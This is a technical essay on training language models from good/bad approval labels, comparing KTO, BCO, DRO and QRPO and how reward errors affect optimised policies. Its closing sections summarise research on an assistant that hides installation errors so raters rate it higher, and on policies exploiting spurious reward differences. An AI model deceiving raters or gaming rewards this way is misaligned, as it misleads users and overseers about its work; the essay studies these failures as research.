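| Second threshold, or a third grade | Mean and spread of each reward, in units of the distance between thresholds | A slightly longer judgement | Known noise shape, and thresholds that everyone shares |
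| Random prices or waiting times | Average reward in money or time, and its distribution | A designed study with many labels | A wide range, and prices that don't affect opinions |
| Four or more grades | Positions of the extra cut-points, with a test of the model | A longer judgement, and clear definitions of each grade | Known noise shape, and cut-points that everyone shares |
| Reference responses | Differences in strictness between groups, and in noise if there are two references | Repeated labels on the same responses | Response consistency and vignette equivalence |
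| Response times | Average strength of preference | Almost nothing beyond recording the time | The drift-diffusion model, a common boundary and predictable reading times |

For most developers, a third grade and a few hidden reference responses are probably the best place to start. Neither requires a new theory of how people make decisions, and the references can reveal whether people have different thresholds. Response times are easier to collect, but hard to interpret for long texts.

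The wording of the thresholds deserves as much care as the statistics. If the developer wants to know when to withhold an answer, the question for the lower threshold should be whether the answer is good enough to send. A reward of zero then means that a typical rater is undecided about sending it.

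## How do training methods fill in what the labels leave open?

Good/bad labels do not determine the threshold or the unit of the reward, and often do not determine the gaps between rewards. Training still has to produce one policy, so the training method settles what the labels leave open, usually through parts of its loss function that look like technical details.

Most methods for unpaired labels skip the separate reward model. Like DPO, they treat the policy itself as a statement about rewards. The implicit reward of a response is

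r̂(x,y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

The implicit reward r̂ is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference policy, and negative if less likely. For the optimal policy, r̂ equals the true reward minus β·log Z(x), which is constant for each prompt. Training adjusts the policy until r̂ fits the labels, and the loss function defines what counts as fitting.

### The KTO loss

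KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is the best-known of these methods. Each label adds a loss of

λ_D·(1 − σ(r̂ − β·z₀)) if the label is good

λ_U·(1 − σ(β·z₀ − r̂)) if the label is bad

The weights λ_D and λ_U both default to 1, and β is 0.1. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy.

The expression σ(r̂ − β·z₀) has the same form as the approval probability in the threshold-crossing model, with β·z₀ as the threshold and the noise scale fixed at 1. In units of the log ratio, which is what training changes, the threshold is z₀ and the noise scale is 1/β.

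KTO's threshold, z₀, comes from the policy, not the raters. It is zero at the start of training, when the policy and the reference are identical, and grows as they move apart. Calculating it exactly would require sampling from the policy, which is slow, so the software pairs each prompt with a response to a different prompt in the same batch, averages the log ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. It uses the result for every example in the batch. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the resulting bias as realistic because people overweight outputs they have recently judged. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, recommends at least four examples per step because smaller batches give a poor estimate. Since the threshold depends on batch size, it is hard to accept as an estimate of raters' standards.

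### What KTO recovers

Suppose raters approve a response with probability p, and let u = r̂ − β·z₀. Since 1 − σ(−u) equals σ(u), the average loss per label is

p·λ_D·(1 − σ(u)) + (1 − p)·λ_U·σ(u)

= p·λ_D − (p·λ_D − (1 − p)·λ_U)·σ(u)

This is a straight line in σ(u), so it is lowest at one end, where σ(u) is 0 or 1. If we ignore for a moment that probabilities must sum to one, the best implicit reward is therefore plus or minus infinity. It is plus infinity if

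p > λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U)

With equal weights, the cut-off is 50 percent. KTO's target reward is then the same for a response with 51 percent approval as for one with 99 percent.

With equal weights, minimising the KTO loss is the same as maximising the sum of (label − ½)·σ(u), which is the maximum score criterion with a smooth curve in place of the jump. KTO therefore recovers which side of a threshold each response is on, assuming only that the noise has a median of zero. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* describes KTO as a variant of logistic regression. The two methods share components, but the description is misleading because logistic regression also recovers distances from the threshold. It can do so because it penalises the logarithm of the predicted probability.

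Theorem 4.3 in the KTO paper includes the constraint on probabilities and gives the same result as this derivation. In the theorem, a prompt has two responses, A and B, and a majority p of raters prefer A. Splitting each comparison into one good and one bad label gives A an approval rate of p and B one of 1 − p, so they fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. With equal weights, the optimal KTO policy always produces A.

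Under DPO, the odds of producing A are instead

(p/(1 − p))^(1/β) · π_ref(A|x)/π_ref(B|x)

If 60 percent of raters prefer A, β is 1 and the reference policy produces B three times as often as A, the DPO policy's odds of A to B are 1 to 2, so it produces B two thirds of the time. This is optimal under the penalised objective, because the reward gap is only log(1.5), or 0.41, which is too small to justify moving far enough from the reference to make A the more likely output. Ethayarajh and colleagues count this result against DPO because it can favour the minority's choice. KTO's optimum does not depend on the size of the majority or on the reference policy.

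The constraint matters more when both responses are on the same side of the cut-off. Suppose A and B are the only two responses, the reference policy produces them equally often, and β is 1. If raters approve A 90 percent of the time and B 80 percent, KTO would like to raise both but can't, and its best policy produces A 57 percent of the time. If the approval rates are 30 and 20 percent, its best policy always produces A. (In a real language model, most of the probability belongs to responses that nobody has labelled, so training can raise or lower both labelled responses at once.)

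In practice, training stops long before any reward becomes infinite. The size of each update is proportional to σ(u)·(1 − σ(u)), which is 0.25 when u is 0 and about 0.007 when u is 5 or −5. The final implicit rewards therefore depend heavily on the learning rate and how long training runs. Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in updates that shrink as u moves away from 0, because a good label on a response with a very negative implicit reward may be a mistake. But they acknowledge that KTO may ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn.

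KTO's cut-off is robust to some labelling errors. If raters click the wrong thumb 10 percent of the time, a response with 90 percent true approval gets 82 percent approval in the labels. Its log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.52, but the response stays on the same side of 50 percent, as every other response does. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, for comparisons, losses with KTO's kind of symmetry keep the same best reward even if errors in one direction are more common. This stronger result doesn't carry over to single labels. If 30 percent of bad labels turn into good ones and no good labels change, a response with 30 percent true approval gets 51 percent in the labels and crosses the cut-off.

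### The weights move the cut-off

The KTO paper and Hugging Face both advise adjusting the weights when one label is much more common than the other, so that the total weight on good labels is between 1 and 4/3 times the total weight on bad ones. If the two totals are equal, the cut-off λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U) equals the overall approval rate in the dataset.

In a dataset where 80 percent of labels are good, this advice puts the cut-off between 75 and 80 percent. KTO then pushes down a response with 70 percent approval, although most raters liked it. That may be what the developer wants, since the response is worse than average, but it means training favors responses that raters approve of more often than usual, rather than all responses that most raters approve of.

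The advice makes more sense if the imbalance comes from missing labels. In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90 percent of the good examples. This reduces a response's approval rate from 50 percent to about 9 percent, and multiplying the good weight by 10 moves the cut-off to about 9 percent too. They used 13.33, which puts it at 7 percent. A developer can't tell from the labels alone whether the imbalance arose this way.

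The choice of weights can have large effects. With λ_U fixed at 1, lowering λ_D from 1 to 0.5 raises the cut-off from 50 to 67 percent. In the KTO paper, that change reduced a model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 30.5 percent.

### BCO and the log-odds

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) uses the logarithm that KTO leaves out. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the implicit reward as the output of a classifier that predicts the label. The loss is

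−log σ(r̂ − δ) if the label is good

−log σ(δ − r̂) if the label is bad

where δ is a shift that plays the part of the threshold. For a response with approval rate p, the average loss is lowest when σ(r̂ − δ) = p, so

r̂ = δ + log(p/(1 − p))

BCO inverts the logistic link. Unlike KTO, it can recover the gaps between rewards, but only if the noise is logistic, with the same scale for every response. The model must also pool similar responses, because a model that can fit every label perfectly can always lower its loss by making its rewards more extreme. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses this property in a proof about comparisons.

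Jung and colleagues justify BCO in a different way, by relating it to DPO. Let a be the implicit reward of a preferred response and b that of a rejected one. DPO's loss for the pair is −log σ(a − b), or log(1 + exp(b − a)). The two BCO losses, with δ = 0, add up to

log((1 + exp(−a))·(1 + exp(b))) = log(1 + exp(b − a) + exp(−a) + exp(b))

The last two terms are positive, so BCO's loss is always larger than DPO's, and reducing it lowers an upper bound on DPO's loss. With the shift, the extra terms become exp(δ − a) + exp(b − δ), and their sum is smallest when δ is halfway between a and b. If a is 3 and b is 1, DPO's loss is 0.13, while BCO's is 1.36 without a shift and 0.63 with δ = 2. In practice, BCO sets δ halfway between the average implicit rewards of the good and bad examples, and smooths it over time.

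BCO minimizes an upper bound on the DPO loss, but it can give a different answer from DPO. Suppose A beats B 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1 under DPO. Splitting each comparison into an approval for the winner and a disapproval for the loser gives A 73 percent approval and B 27 percent. Their log-odds are 1 and −1, so the gap under BCO is 2.

### One constant cannot fit every prompt

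Implicit rewards have a limitation that ordinary reward models don't. The definition of r̂ means that π_ref·exp(r̂/β) equals π. Since the policy's probabilities for each prompt must sum to one,

Σ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r̂(x,y)/β) = 1

where the sum runs over all responses to the prompt. In other words, the reference-weighted average of exp(r̂/β) must equal 1 for every prompt. Implicit rewards can't all be positive on a prompt where every answer is good, because the policy can't make every answer more likely.

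This conflicts with BCO's use of a single δ for all prompts. Take β = 1 and two prompts, each with two responses that the reference policy produces equally often. On the first prompt, raters approve the responses 90 and 80 percent of the time, so the odds of approval are 9 and 4. To match these rates, BCO needs exp(r̂) to equal 9·exp(δ) and 4·exp(δ). These average 6.5·exp(δ), and the average must be 1, so δ = −1.87. On the second prompt, the approval rates are 30 and 20 percent, and the same calculation gives δ = 1.08.

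Using one δ for both prompts distorts the policy. With the right δ for each prompt, a policy trained with BCO would produce the better response 69 percent of the time on the first prompt and 63 percent on the second. With a shared δ of −0.4, roughly midway between the two right values, the best-fitting policy changes too little on the first prompt, where raters are pleased, and produces the better response 55 percent of the time. On the second prompt, where raters are displeased, it changes too much and produces the better response 88 percent of the time.

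Training can reduce some of this conflict by shifting probability away from unlabelled responses. On the first prompt, it could make both labelled responses more likely and all the others less likely. But if the labelled responses are typical of what the reference policy produces, the unlabelled ones are about as good, so there is no reason to make them less likely.

A separate reward model avoids the problem because it can give high rewards to every response to a prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that if the labels are numerical ratings, fitting such a model pulls its average reward for each prompt towards the raters' average.

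BCO has a second component that turns out to help. Jung and colleagues noticed that good and bad labels often come from different kinds of prompt. A model that writes well but codes badly will collect good labels on writing and bad ones on code. To correct for this, they train a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the label will be good, and multiply the loss on each bad example by the predicted odds, w(x). The best implicit reward then becomes

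r̂ = δ + log(p/(1 − p)) − log w(x)

so the correction gives each prompt its own threshold. In the example, the average approval rates on the two prompts are 85 and 25 percent, so w is 5.67 and 0.33. The δ that each prompt needs changes from −1.87 and 1.08 to −0.14 and −0.02, and a single value nearly fits both.

### Methods with a constant for each prompt

Other methods estimate the constant directly. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, criticise KTO for assuming that Z(x) is the same for every prompt in a batch. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), trains a second network V(x) alongside the policy and minimises the average of

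(reward − V(x) − r̂(x,y))²

The optimal policy and V(x) = β·log Z(x) together are provably the unique solution if the data cover the same responses as the reference policy.

For thumbs-up data, the DRO paper suggests a reward of 1 for each good label and 0 for each bad one. The squared loss then makes r̂ + V(x) approach the average label, which is the approval rate p. DRO therefore treats the approval rate as the reward and needs no latent threshold. A developer who believes in a latent reward could still justify this if raters' thresholds were spread evenly over a wide range, since approval would then rise linearly with reward. In other cases, DRO compresses differences among the best responses and among the worst.

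Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) shows that estimating it by sampling from that policy is often infeasible, because rare responses with high rewards dominate the average. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a usable estimate takes about 10^40 samples.

QRPO replaces each reward with its rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. A response better than 90 percent of them gets 0.9. These ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original rewards were, so the normalizing constant Z is β·(exp(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy draws about 63 percent of its responses from the reference policy's best tenth.

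QRPO was designed for numerical rewards, but its use of ranks suits approval labels well. Ranks depend only on the order of the responses, which the labels identify even if the link is unknown, provided that judgements of every response are equally noisy. A threshold that varies by prompt doesn't affect the ranks either. The drawback is that a trivial improvement and a huge one count equally if they move a response past the same number of others.

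If rewards are 0 or 1 and a fraction q of the reference policy's responses to a prompt earn 1, then the constant is Z(x) = 1 − q + q·exp(1/β), so knowing Z(x) is equivalent to knowing the success rate on that prompt. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) uses this relationship to measure each prompt's difficulty. *DISA* (2026) warns that when a network learns Z(x) and the policy together, errors in Z(x) pass directly into the policy. It therefore estimates log Z(x) before training and freezes the estimate.

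The table applies four methods to the two prompts above, with β = 1 and only two possible responses.

| Method | What the implicit reward aims at | Assumption that would justify it | Share of the better response (90% and 80% approval) | Share of the better response (30% and 20% approval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO, equal weights | Plus or minus infinity | Noise has median zero | 57% | 100% |
| BCO, with the right δ for each prompt | Log-odds of approval | Logistic noise of equal scale | 69% | 63% |
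| DRO | Approval rate | Thresholds spread evenly over a wide range | 52% | 52% |
| QRPO | Rank within the prompt | Only the order matters | 62% | 62% |

### How the methods compare in experiments

The main comparisons of KTO, BCO and DPO date from 2024 and used models that are small and weak by current standards. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the model scored 39.0 percent before preference training, 40.0 percent after DPO and 53.5 percent after KTO. KTO still scored 50.0 percent with only one response per prompt, so it didn't need both responses from each pair.

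In a separate test with a Mistral model, human judges preferred KTO's responses over the dataset's own good examples 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 62.1 percent for DPO's. Each figure comes from 214 judgements.

Removing the KL estimate z₀ from KTO lowered the GSM8K score from 53.5 to 49.5 percent and the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 49.0 percent. A modest effect might be expected, since z₀ changes the path of training but not the pointwise optimum. Hugging Face now offers a related loss without z₀, for cases where the good examples are better than the model's usual output.

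Replacing KTO's loss with its logarithm reduced the scores more, to 42.5 and 43.2 percent. This variant is cross-entropy with z₀ as the threshold, so the loss that can recover log-odds performed worse than the one that recovers only which side of the threshold a reward falls on. This is possibly because cross-entropy keeps producing large gradients on examples whose labels it can't fit, whether the label is a mistake or the threshold is wrong for the prompt.

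Jung and colleagues' results suggest that the threshold was at least part of the problem. Plain cross-entropy did worse than DPO in their experiments, but adding the shift δ improved it with both models on both datasets, and the shifted version beat DPO in two of the four combinations. On Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human comparisons, KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement.

Another experiment simulated thumbs-up data by labelling a response good only if it had the highest helpfulness score. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 1.6-billion-parameter model won 12.2 percent of the time with plain cross-entropy, 13.8 percent with the shift, 14.8 percent with the prompt weights and 16.2 percent with both. These differences are small and were reported without error bars.

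A more direct test of the prompt problem took most of its good examples from one kind of task and most of its bad examples from another. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both labels, both KTO and a version of BCO without prompt weights made the model worse than its starting point on the task with mostly bad labels, while full BCO still improved it. This would be expected if a shared threshold causes responses to be treated as bad because they answer a hard kind of prompt.

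In Richemond and colleagues' experiments, DRO beat KTO in 63 percent of comparisons with a 770-million-parameter model and 57 percent with a 3-billion-parameter one, according to an AI judge. But DRO had more information, because it received numerical scores while KTO received only whether each score was above the batch average. A better test of the constant compared two versions of DRO against the starting model. The version with a single value of V for the whole batch won 72.1 percent of the time, and the version with multiple values won 76.6 percent.

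More recent work suggests that the source of the responses can matter more than the choice of loss. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions with KTO, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. With these methods, labelling fresh responses from the current policy gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on a fixed dataset. They closed the gap without fresh responses by regularly replacing the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy and limiting the influence of individual tokens' log ratios on training. Replacing the reference also resets every implicit reward to zero, so the final log ratio measures only the change since the last replacement.

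### Labels without a judgement

*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (May 2026) uses "good" even more loosely. Its method, C-BPO, adapts a model to one user by treating that user's past writing as good and other people's writing as bad, though nobody has approved or disapproved of either.

With BCO's loss, the best implicit reward is then δ plus the log of how much more common a text is in this user's writing than in other people's. This reward measures how distinctive the text is, so clarity doesn't raise the reward of a sentence that anyone might write. KTO and BCO both scored below ordinary fine-tuning on the user's own writing in all five tasks, measured by the output's word overlap with what the user had actually written.

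C-BPO treats other people's writing as a mixture, a fraction α of which this user might have written. It subtracts α times the loss that the user's own texts would incur if they were labelled bad, then divides by 1 − α. If a text is k times as common in the user's writing as in other people's, the target changes from log(k) to

log(k·(1 − α)/(1 − α·k))

for k below 1/α. For α = 0.3, a text that is twice as common moves from 0.69 to 1.25, and one that is half as common moves from −0.69 to −0.89. Both formulas increase with k, so with unlimited data the correction changes the gaps between texts but not their order.

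C-BPO had the highest word overlap on all five tasks. On writing abstracts, for example, it scored 0.398, compared with 0.378 for ordinary fine-tuning, 0.373 for BCO and 0.370 for KTO. C-BPO tracks the average rewards of good and bad examples separately, so that a surplus of bad examples can't shift the threshold δ towards their average. Without this separate tracking, the method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the user had written little and other people's texts outnumbered the user's own.

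### Do good models need an identified reward?

A developer who only wants the model to improve doesn't need to know the level of the reward for each prompt, because, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also notes, it doesn't affect the optimal policy.

Ethayarajh and colleagues gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, then trained on these rewards with an offline version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The results matched DPO's for every model they tried except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. Hugging Face reports that some users have run KTO successfully with only good labels or only bad ones. Labels of only one kind cannot be used to estimate how approval rates differ between responses.

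A useful policy doesn't require a correct reward. Moving probability from mostly disliked responses to mostly liked ones is an improvement under almost any assumptions, and it only requires knowing which responses belong to each group. But the methods differ in how much probability they move. In the table, policies trained on the same labels choose the better of two disliked responses from 52 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the method. A developer can tune β to make two methods match on one prompt, but they will still differ on others. For example, DRO treats a rise in approval from 80 to 90 percent the same as a rise from 20 to 30 percent, while BCO doesn't.

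Benchmarks can help choose between these conventions, but mostly for the tasks they cover. They measure whether a model gets an answer right or wins a comparison, where what matters most is which side of the approval threshold an answer falls on and how answers rank. They are less useful for deciding how much probability a policy should leave on a second-best answer, or how to weigh a small gain on many prompts against a large loss on a few.

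The objection fails if the developer later uses the log ratios as scores, for instance to filter a dataset or choose which answers a human should check. After KTO training, the log ratios largely reflect how long training pushed each response in one direction. After BCO training, their zero point differs from prompt to prompt. A separate reward model fitted to the same labels with cross-entropy works better for these purposes, because it can at least represent that raters like every answer to one prompt and none to another.

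## What happens when a policy is optimised against the recovered reward?

An error in the recovered reward does harm only if it changes what the policy does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test. Ambiguity about the reward is harmless for an intended use if all the rewards that fit the data equally well give the same result in that use.

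The theorems cover tasks with many steps, but they become simple when a policy gives one response to a prompt and then stops. Without a penalty, the best policy picks the response with the highest reward, so changing the rewards doesn't affect it as long as the same response stays on top. With a penalty, the best policy spreads its probability according to the gaps between rewards, so it stays the same only if the rewards of all responses to a prompt shift by the same amount.

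### Errors in level

A wrong approval threshold, or one that differs between prompts, shifts the recovered reward by the same amount for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect a policy trained prompt by prompt.

Adding the same constant to every reward can change the best policy when the policy can influence how many rewards it collects. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that loses 1 point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. Adding 2 to every reward turns each loss into a gain of 1, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. Comparisons between stretches of behaviour of equal length can't detect the change, because both stretches gain the same amount.

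If a developer adds up a chatbot's rewards over the turns of a conversation, optimisation can favour longer conversations. Suppose one policy solves the user's problem in a single turn with a reward of 2, and another takes four turns with a reward of 1 each. The totals are 2 and 4, so the slower policy scores higher. If the developer subtracts a threshold of 1 from every reward, the totals become 1 and 0, and the faster policy scores higher. Approval labels can supply a zero point, but it marks where raters start to say "good", which may not be where another turn becomes worth the user's time.

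### Errors in scale and spacing

Suppose β is 1 and the reference policy gives two responses equally often. If the true reward gap is 1, a policy trained on the true reward gives the better response 73 percent of the time. If the recovered gap is 2, a policy trained on the recovered reward gives it 88 percent of the time, which is too often.

If a single recovered reward is twice its true size, a developer can correct for this by doubling β, or by fixing the policy's divergence from the reference as Kallus proposes. Neither works if the error affects only one of several rewards that the developer adds together. Suppose response A is 2 units more helpful than B but 1.5 units less safe. The total is 0.5 higher for A, so the policy chooses A 62 percent of the time. If the safety raters are half as noisy as the helpfulness raters, and the analyst sets both noise scales to 1, the recovered safety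 gap doubles to 3. The total is then 1 higher for B, and the policy chooses A only 27 percent of the time. No value of β can undo this, because β scales the total without changing its sign.

No single choice of β removes differences in scale between prompts, either. In the earlier example of code and political answers, disagreement about standards shrank the recovered gap for politics to 0.45, although the true gap was 1. With β = 1, the policy chooses the better answer 73 percent of the time for code and 61 percent for politics. Lowering β until politics reaches 73 percent raises code to 90 percent.

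Errors in the spacing of rewards are hardest to notice among the best responses. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) compare a response that beats a reference answer 99 percent of the time with one that beats it 99.9 percent of the time. If the reward is the log-odds of winning, training with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by about 10, though a user would hardly notice the difference between them. They propose using the logarithm of the win probability as the reward instead, which multiplies the odds by only 1.01.

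For approval labels, their proposal makes the reward log P(good). With β = 1, the trained policy is then

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·P(good)

A developer would get this distribution by sampling from the reference policy and keeping only the responses that a rater approves. This doesn't require knowing the link, since the labels determine P(good) directly.

The logarithm also changes how rewards combine. Suppose one response has a 90 percent chance of being judged helpful and the same chance of being judged harmless, while another has chances of 45 and 99 percent. The log-odds add up to 4.39 for each response, so both earn the same total reward. Adding the log probabilities instead favours the first response, because its chance of passing both tests is 81 percent rather than 45, assuming the two judgements are independent for any given response. In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, a separate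 AI judge found that the transformed rewards improved helpfulness and harmlessness together more than the raw rewards did at every penalty strength tested.

### Errors in order

If the recovered reward ranks two responses in the wrong order, optimising against it trains the policy towards the worse one. This happened in the example of free users and paying customers, where the new model's response was 1 unit better but looked 1 unit worse because its raters were stricter. The table shows how often a policy would choose the better response if the reference policy gives both equally often.

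| β | Gap of 1 recovered correctly | Gap recovered as 2 | Gap recovered as −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 98% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 98% | Over 99.9% | 2% |

As the penalty weight β falls, the policies optimised against rewards with the right and wrong scales both converge on the better response. The policy optimised against a reward that ranks the responses in the wrong order moves further from it. A strong penalty therefore limits the damage from ranking errors, but it also gives up some improvement where the ranking is right.

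Strong optimisation also selects for such errors, because the responses with the highest recovered rewards, out of a huge number of possible responses, are likely to include some that the reward model badly overrates. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes a controlled experiment from 2023 in which the training reward kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the score from a stronger reward model, used as a stand-in for true quality, rose at first and then fell.

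Even knowing the exact order of the rewards may not be enough when a response can turn out well or badly, because the average reward depends on the gaps between them. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can stay safe for a reward of 0 or take an even chance of winning or losing, where losing gives −10. The risk is worth taking if winning gives 11 but not if it gives 9, though the order of the outcomes is the same. Skalse and colleagues likewise find that most of the kinds of data they study are enough to compute an optimal policy, but noiseless comparisons are not, because they reveal only order.

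### Maximising approval itself

A developer could avoid these difficulties by training the policy to maximise its approval rate, which needs no link, zero point or unit. But this target also determines how the policy trades off risk against expected reward.

Let T be the threshold of a randomly chosen rater, with any noise counted as part of the threshold, and let G(r) be the share of thresholds at or below r. A response that always has reward r gets an approval rate of G(r). If its reward R varies, because it works well for some users and badly for others, and R is independent of T, then

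P(good) = P(T ≤ R) = E[G(R)]

The right-hand side is an expected utility with utility function G, so maximising approval means maximising expected utility. The distribution of thresholds determines how much each level of reward counts. *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) shows the converse, that a person who maximises the expected value of a bounded, increasing utility function behaves like someone maximising the chance of beating a random benchmark.

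Suppose rewards measure how much users gain or lose, and raters see the outcome before they label it. Response C, which might be a command that usually tidies a disk but occasionally wipes it, has a reward of 1 with probability 0.95 and −100 otherwise. Response D has a reward of 0.5 with probability 0.9 and −0.1 otherwise. If every rater approves outcomes with rewards above a threshold of 0, C gets 95 percent approval and D gets 90 percent, but C's average reward is −4.05 and D's is 0.44.

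Increasing C's loss from 100 to a million wouldn't change its approval rate, because a threshold of 0 gives every failure a utility of 0. Moderate variation in thresholds doesn't help much. With normally distributed thresholds (mean 0, standard deviation 1), approval is 80 percent for C and 67 percent for D. If thresholds were spread evenly from −100 to 1, G would be a straight line and approval would rank responses by their average reward. C would then get 95.0 percent approval and D 99.4 percent. But that would require many raters who approve of almost anything short of a disaster.

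Thresholds that cluster around a typical value give G an S shape, which makes a policy avoid risk on some prompts and seek it on others. A safe answer with a reward of 1 has the same average reward as a gamble with an even chance of 3 or −1. If thresholds are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, raters approve the safe answer 84 percent of the time and the gamble 58 percent. If the mean threshold is 2, they approve the safe answer 16 percent of the time and the gamble 42 percent. The policy then learns to gamble, because raters already reject most safe answers, and a bad outcome loses less approval than a good one gains.

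Approval labels also don't distinguish between good answers. With a threshold of 0 and no noise, training doesn't favour a response with a reward of 10 over one with a reward of 0.1.

That can be an advantage if the recorded differences are spurious. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a popular reward model on a question asking for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, and −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year. A policy can learn to exploit such differences between equally correct answers. The researchers therefore merged rewards that were too close to tell apart, given how much each one varied when they randomly switched off small parts of the reward model.

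Policies trained on merged rewards scored more than one standard deviation higher than those trained on raw rewards in 10 of 24 comparisons. The other 14 showed no clear difference, though in one of them a failed training run lowered the average mathematics score from 51.6 to 33.4 percent. It also matters where the boundaries between groups are placed. Splitting the rewards into two groups at the median separated good answers from bad ones only about two thirds of the time, compared with 83 to 97 percent for the merged rewards.

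A defender of approval could also question the use of average reward to judge C worse. Castagnoli and Li Calzi point out that the chance of beating a benchmark stays the same under any increasing transformation applied to both the outcomes and the benchmark. The approval rate, unlike average reward, therefore doesn't rely on claims that one gap is twice another. If the penalty for C's failures is below 10.2, C has the higher average, but the labels are the same either way. This is a good reason not to infer average rewards from approval labels, but it doesn't make approval a safe target when failures can be severe. It means the developer has to learn about severity from some other source.

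One option is to ask raters about the risk itself instead of the result. A rater who knows that command C wipes the disk one time in twenty can reject it even when it works. Bouyssou and Marchant, in *Subjective expected utility without preferences*, give conditions under which judgements of whole acts as "attractive" or "unattractive" imply a utility function for their consequences. But the acts have to vary. Skalse and colleagues prove that data fixing only each act's average value at one set of odds place no constraint on its value at different odds. Labels from a test system where the command rarely fails may therefore be no guide to its value on a system where it fails often.

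The whole argument assumes that thresholds are independent of rewards. *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) treats expected utility as the special case in which this holds. Suppose easy and hard questions are equally common, and raters require a reward of at least 2 on easy questions and at least 0 on hard ones. A policy that earns 2 on easy questions and 0 on hard ones gets 100 percent approval, while one that earns 0 on easy questions and 2 on hard ones gets 50 percent. Both policies earn 0 half the time and 2 half the time, so their expected utilities are equal under every utility function. When thresholds depend on content, a policy that maximises approval learns to meet raters' expectations, which may be lowest where users most need a good answer.

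### When the rater's own reward is the wrong target

Even a developer who perfectly recovers the reward behind the rater's judgement can train a bad policy if the rater didn't know what the model had done.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study raters who see only part of what happened. They note that ChatGPT users give thumbs up or thumbs down without seeing the web pages ChatGPT has read. In their model, the rater forms a belief about the hidden events and judges the expected reward under that belief. Standard training then recovers how good the behaviour looks to the rater, which can differ from how good it is.

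The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a visible failure has a reward of −5, doing nothing has a reward of 0, and a failure with the error hidden has a reward of −6. Doing nothing and hiding a failure both leave an empty log. A rater who thinks the two are equally likely values an empty log at −3, so hiding the failure looks better than showing it, though it is worse. The rater would prefer the visible error only if they thought an empty log had more than an 83 percent chance of hiding a failure.

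The threshold-crossing model could be exactly right in this example. The labels would then correctly show that the rater values an empty log at −3, and neither more labels nor a better link function would change the result.

Lang and colleagues consider the case where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. They prove that a policy that is optimal for the recovered reward but not for the true one must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any truly optimal policy that training would reject. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better than the truly optimal one partly by making the rater overestimate it more. In overjustification, the policy sacrifices real value to stop the rater from underestimating it. For instance, an assistant may print long logs that the user doesn't want, because a suspicious user would read silence as a sign that it had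 skipped the work.

Knowing exactly what the rater believes doesn't always solve the problem. For example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The rater's judgements therefore depend only on the average value of the two cases, weighted by the rater's beliefs. A reward function that values suppression very highly fits the data as well as the true one if it values the other case low enough to keep that average the same. When Lang and colleagues built the rater's beliefs into training on four toy problems, the policy was optimal in three, while standard training produced an optimal policy in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the data did not determine the best policy.

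### Preparing for every reward that fits

When several rewards fit the data, most methods pick one and optimise it as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping all the rewards that fit, which they call the feasible set. They evaluate each possible decision under the reward in the set that gives it the worst result, then choose the decision with the best worst-case result.

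When a developer is choosing a policy, the loss is the policy's regret, which is how far its average reward falls short of the best policy's under the same reward. If the true reward is in the feasible set, the actual loss can't exceed the worst-case loss over that set, which the developer can calculate before using the policy. If the worst-case loss is too high, the developer knows that the data are insufficient.

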